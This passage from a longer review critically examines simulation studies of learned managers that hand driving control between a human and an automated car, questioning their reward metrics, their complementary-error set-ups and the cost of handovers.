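The simulator shows the road from above, with cars as rectangles. The managed car crosses either a T-junction or a four-way intersection at up to 13.5 metres per second (49 km/h). It follows a fixed route, so the driver only decides when to speed up or slow down. The other cars do not react to it, so it crashes unless its driver notices them and gives way.

The human and the machine each have an impairment that is either mild enough to drive safely with or severe enough to cause a crash. Either both would drive safely, only the human would, only the machine would, or neither would. A crash is avoidable if at least one of them would have driven safely.

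The trained manager had no avoidable crashes in any scenario. Fuchs and colleagues compared it with a manager that chose the driver at random every 10 to 40 steps, which had up to 26 avoidable crashes in a single test. The average rewards imply about 50 drives per test, so the random manager crashed in about half its drives at worst, as one would expect from a single 50/50 choice of driver before the junction.

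The paper also reports that the random manager's average reward was up to 390% worse. This percentage is nearly meaningless because it depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. Adding 1,000 points to the reward for every drive would not change how anyone drives, but would shrink the 390% to about 10%.

The trained manager also often switched drivers for no benefit. The table shows the average number of switches per drive when either driver would have succeeded, with quick reversals in brackets.

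| Impairments | T-junction | Four-way intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Both have part of their view blocked | 6.1 (0.1) | 1.0 (0.0) |
| Human in fog; machine's view partly blocked | 4.6 (0.3) | 0.0 (0.0) |
| Human in darkness; machine's view partly blocked | 22.0 (2.0) | 20.0 (4.0) |
| Human's view partly blocked; machine misses cars of one colour | 7.1 (2.0) | 2.0 (0.4) |
| Both in fog; machine also misses cars of one colour | 30.6 (16.5) | 0.0 (0.0) |

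The ideal number in every cell is zero. In the worst cell, the drive lasts about 18 seconds (177 steps of 0.1 seconds), and each driver has control for an average of 0.6 seconds at a time. That is too short for a real person to put down her phone before losing control again. Fuchs and colleagues suggest penalising every change of driver in future work, and they expect this would hardly affect how often the car gets through.

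Changing drivers during the drive was never necessary. Whenever only one driver could succeed, that driver could have completed the whole drive alone, so a manager that chose a driver at the start and never switched would have done just as well. The study therefore shows that software can learn to recognise the less impaired driver, but it doesn't test whether control should switch between drivers while the car is moving.

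### What the researchers assumed, and why

Fuchs and colleagues start from the acknowledged simplification that both drivers stay as alert as they can and are ready to take control as soon as the manager decides. They use the penalty for quick reversals to discourage switching that would tire or endanger a real person. But the penalty only counts reversals. It doesn't make the simulated human slower or clumsier after a handover, as real people were in the takeover experiments.

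The two drivers also follow the same rules and differ only in what they can detect. The researchers set it up this way so that any crash would result from a failure of sensing. They also argue that a carmaker would not deploy a system that drove worse than a person under the same conditions. Giving both drivers the same rules is fair in a study of sensing, but it leaves out errors of understanding, like the machine's at the spilled load, and errors of judgement, like the commuter's speed in the fog.

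Because the researchers chose each driver's impairments separately, the drivers' errors are complementary by design. If the four combinations of impaired and unimpaired drivers are equally common, each driver alone fails in two of them, and a perfect manager fails only when both are impaired. The manager would therefore halve the failures however the drivers were built. Crash data are needed to show how far the errors of real drivers and machines overlap, and Waymo's record shows no ordinary category of driving in which people do better.

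The approach goes back to a simpler experiment in *A Cognitive Framework for Delegation Between Error-Prone AI and Human Agents*, in which Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2022) had two programs find their way through a grid of squares and walls, with a very similar reward. One program, based on a psychological model of memory, stood in for the human. The researchers scattered error squares at random, some affecting one program, some the other and some both. A program moving from one of its own error squares had, for example, a 25% chance of making a mistake. The error-prone programs did up to about 80% better under a manager. The errors were again complementary because the researchers had placed them that way.

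The simulated human also always takes the wheel when the manager assigns it to her and lets go when the manager takes it away. A real driver at Level 3 can take control at any time, so if the manager assigned the driving to the machine, it would have to either advise her to let go or override her like a guardian.

### Waiting until the car breaks a limit

A manager that chooses a driver ten times a second is impractical, so in 2024 Fuchs and colleagues replaced it with one that leaves the same driver in control until the car goes too fast, gets too close to another vehicle or crashes. The manager then chooses again, and may keep the same driver. In training, its penalty was 75 for a collision, 20 for getting too close and 5 for speeding.

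This manager also needs less private information. It has no access to either driver's goals and doesn't monitor each action. It learns from the situations in which it has to intervene and from how the drive ends.

The researchers first paired a driver that had perfect detection with an impaired one. The manager learned to rely on the unimpaired driver and did about as well as that driver alone. This is the right result, since switching gains nothing when one driver is always better.

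The manager helped more when both drivers were impaired. In one pairing, the human saw poorly outside the headlights and the machine sometimes missed cars of a certain colour. The managed car completed over 54% more right turns and over 175% more left turns than the better of the two drivers alone. (The abstract gives 187% as the gain over the best single driver, but the detailed results give it as the gain over a random manager.) Fuchs and colleagues suggest that the manager may have used the machine while other cars were in the dark and the human when a car of that colour came into the headlights. If so, switching during the drive improved performance, which the 2023 study could not show.

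But a gain of 175% is possible only if the better driver completed at most 36% of the turns, since no one can complete more than 100%. Real drivers crash so rarely that the drawbacks of each handover matter far more.

Waiting for a violation also leaves little time to change drivers. The drivers' minimum safe distance is 10 metres, and the manager's limit is similar. At the simulation's top speed of 9.5 metres per second, the car covers that distance in about one second, much less than the average takeover time. A machine that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared can stop in just over 9 metres, which is enough to avoid a stationary obstacle. When a violation occurs, the car should therefore brake by itself, as a guardian would, and leave the choice of driver for later.

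Seeing better also did not always lead to better driving. In some of the night tests, the human driver crashed more often when the researchers made the darkness less severe. They think the driver probably noticed and responded to the wrong car while missing the one it was about to hit. A manager that always preferred the driver with the clearer view would therefore sometimes choose wrongly, even in this simple world.

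Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2024) asked in *Optimizing Risk-averse Human-AI Hybrid Teams* how close such a manager comes to the best possible choices. They again used grids of squares, where a computer can calculate the best choices exactly. The team members were programs that differed in how far they kept from dangerous squares, and the manager stepped in when a team came closer than its own limit. Each team's score was the number of steps plus interventions, so lower was better.

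Most scores were at or near the optimum. In one grid, teams with similar attitudes to risk scored the best possible 8.0, while teams that included a program that ignored danger scored about 9.5. In a maze, teams of cautious programs scored 17, when the best possible score was 15, because neither member would take the short route past a dangerous square. The manager could only choose among the drivers it had, so it would not help at the spilled load if neither the commuter nor the machine would cross the solid line.

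Every program in this study reached its goal in every test. The results therefore show that a manager can learn to choose efficiently among competent drivers, but they provide little evidence about whether it can prevent crashes.

### Learning a particular driver's habits

The error rates in the worked example are averages, but a manager has to deal with one person. Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, designed an algorithm that learns how each driver behaves and adjusts its switching to suit. It minimises the total, over a whole drive, of

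harm from each action + cost of who has control + cost of switching

The algorithm extends the expected-harm rule in two ways. It includes a cost of control, which lets a designer limit how much the human has to drive. It also plans backwards from the end of the drive, so it can leave control unchanged when a stretch is too short to justify switching twice.

To test it, the researchers simulated a three-lane road made of squares. The penalty is 0 for driving on clear road, 2 for grass, 4 for stones and 10 for hitting a car. The simulated human looks at the squares directly ahead, misjudges each penalty by a random amount, and steers for the square where it seems lowest. In the main test, these errors have a standard deviation of 2, so the driver prefers grass to clear road about one time in four, but a car to clear road only about once in 5,000. The machine had learned to drive on roads that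 started without traffic, so it was nearly perfect on empty roads and poor on busy ones.

After enough practice, the algorithm let the machine drive in light traffic and switched to the human as traffic grew heavier. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues also proved that, while learning, the algorithm falls short of the best possible switching by a total that grows at most roughly with the square root of the number of steps driven. The limit on the average shortfall per step therefore roughly halves each time the number of steps quadruples. In the simulation, the total shortfall grew in proportion to the distance when either driver kept control throughout.

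In another test, ten simulated drivers ranged from nearly perfect to very erratic, and each got a separate switching policy. The algorithm learned faster than a standard alternative because it pooled what it learned about the road across drivers while learning each driver's habits separately. A car could use the same idea to treat a sober driver differently from a drunk one on the same street.

Here too, the set-up produces the complementary errors, since the researchers trained the machine for empty roads and then tested it in traffic. They also assume that switching doesn't change how the human drives, which they acknowledge is often false. The algorithm applies a penalty for each switch, but the researchers choose its size. If they set it too low, the algorithm will switch too often, and data on how the drivers perform won't correct this.

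### A human who misses cars after a switch

Straitouri, Singla and colleagues (2021) dealt with part of this problem in *Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage*, using a similar simulated road. They trained the machine and the manager together so that the machine could specialise in the situations where it would be driving. The first of two training stages used recordings of the human driving alone. In the second, the manager switched between the drivers and learned from the results.

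They tried three scenarios:

- The human ignored cars and the machine ignored grass. With free switching, the machine drove about 45% of the time, and the pair did better than either alone.
- The human ignored cars and the machine saw everything, but each step of machine control carried a cost, because the human wanted to keep driving. The machine drove about 25% of the time, mainly to avoid danger.
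- The human ignored grass, the machine ignored stones, and the human also missed any car at the moment of switching.

In the last scenario, handing over control has a real downside. In one example, a manager whose machine had been trained beforehand switched to the human to avoid a stone, and the human, who had only just taken over, then drove dangerously close to a car. The manager that had trained together with its machine kept the machine in control at the same point.

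This is the best evidence in these papers that a manager can learn when not to hand over, even without data on how long the human's lapse will last. But the lapse happened every time and lasted just one step of a 20-step drive. Real drivers can take many seconds to steer steadily again, and some recover much faster than others.

The manager also had to make bad handovers to learn from them. Recordings of someone driving alone contain no handovers, so the manager could not learn about bad ones in the first stage. In this scenario, the second stage took 200,000 simulated drives. A carmaker could not let the manager train that way with customers on public roads.

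### How much driving would a manager need?

A manager that learns only from crashes would never collect enough errors in a single car to work out whether the human or the machine is better at unusual scenes. In the worked example, the machine makes 30 errors per million miles driven in unusual scenes, which make up 5% of the driving. If the machine did all the driving, it would make one such error every 670,000 miles, or about every 63 years at the average American mileage. The human would take ten times as long to make one.

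A carmaker can assess its driving system sooner by pooling data from every car with the same software, although a major update may make the old data misleading. Pooling data from human drivers would hide the differences between them. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues avoid waiting for crashes by having their algorithm learn from every action a driver takes. This works on a road made of squares because they set the harm of each action in advance. On a real road, somebody would first have to decide how dangerous each action is, such as passing a parked van at 25 mph with half a metre to spare.

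Recorded near-crashes could fill some of the gap. They would help most with errors that develop visibly, such as late braking, and less with rare scenes that human drivers usually handle without incident.

None of the six papers tested its manager on people. Fuchs and colleagues propose more realistic simulators and then experiments with real users, who could also say whether they would accept such a manager. Balazadeh Meresht, Straitouri and their colleagues call for tests on real systems. A useful first experiment would put real drivers in a simulator, measure how each performs in fog and in confusing scenes, and compare the manager with the best single driver instead of a random choice. It would also have to include every crash caused by a handover in the manager's crash count.

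A simpler rule, like the one de Winter and colleagues tested, switches the automation on whenever the driver is distracted. It needs one measurement of the driver and no estimate of the driver's or the automation's error rate. But if the commuter glanced at her phone just before the mattresses, the rule would switch control to the automation at the one point on the journey where she was the better driver.
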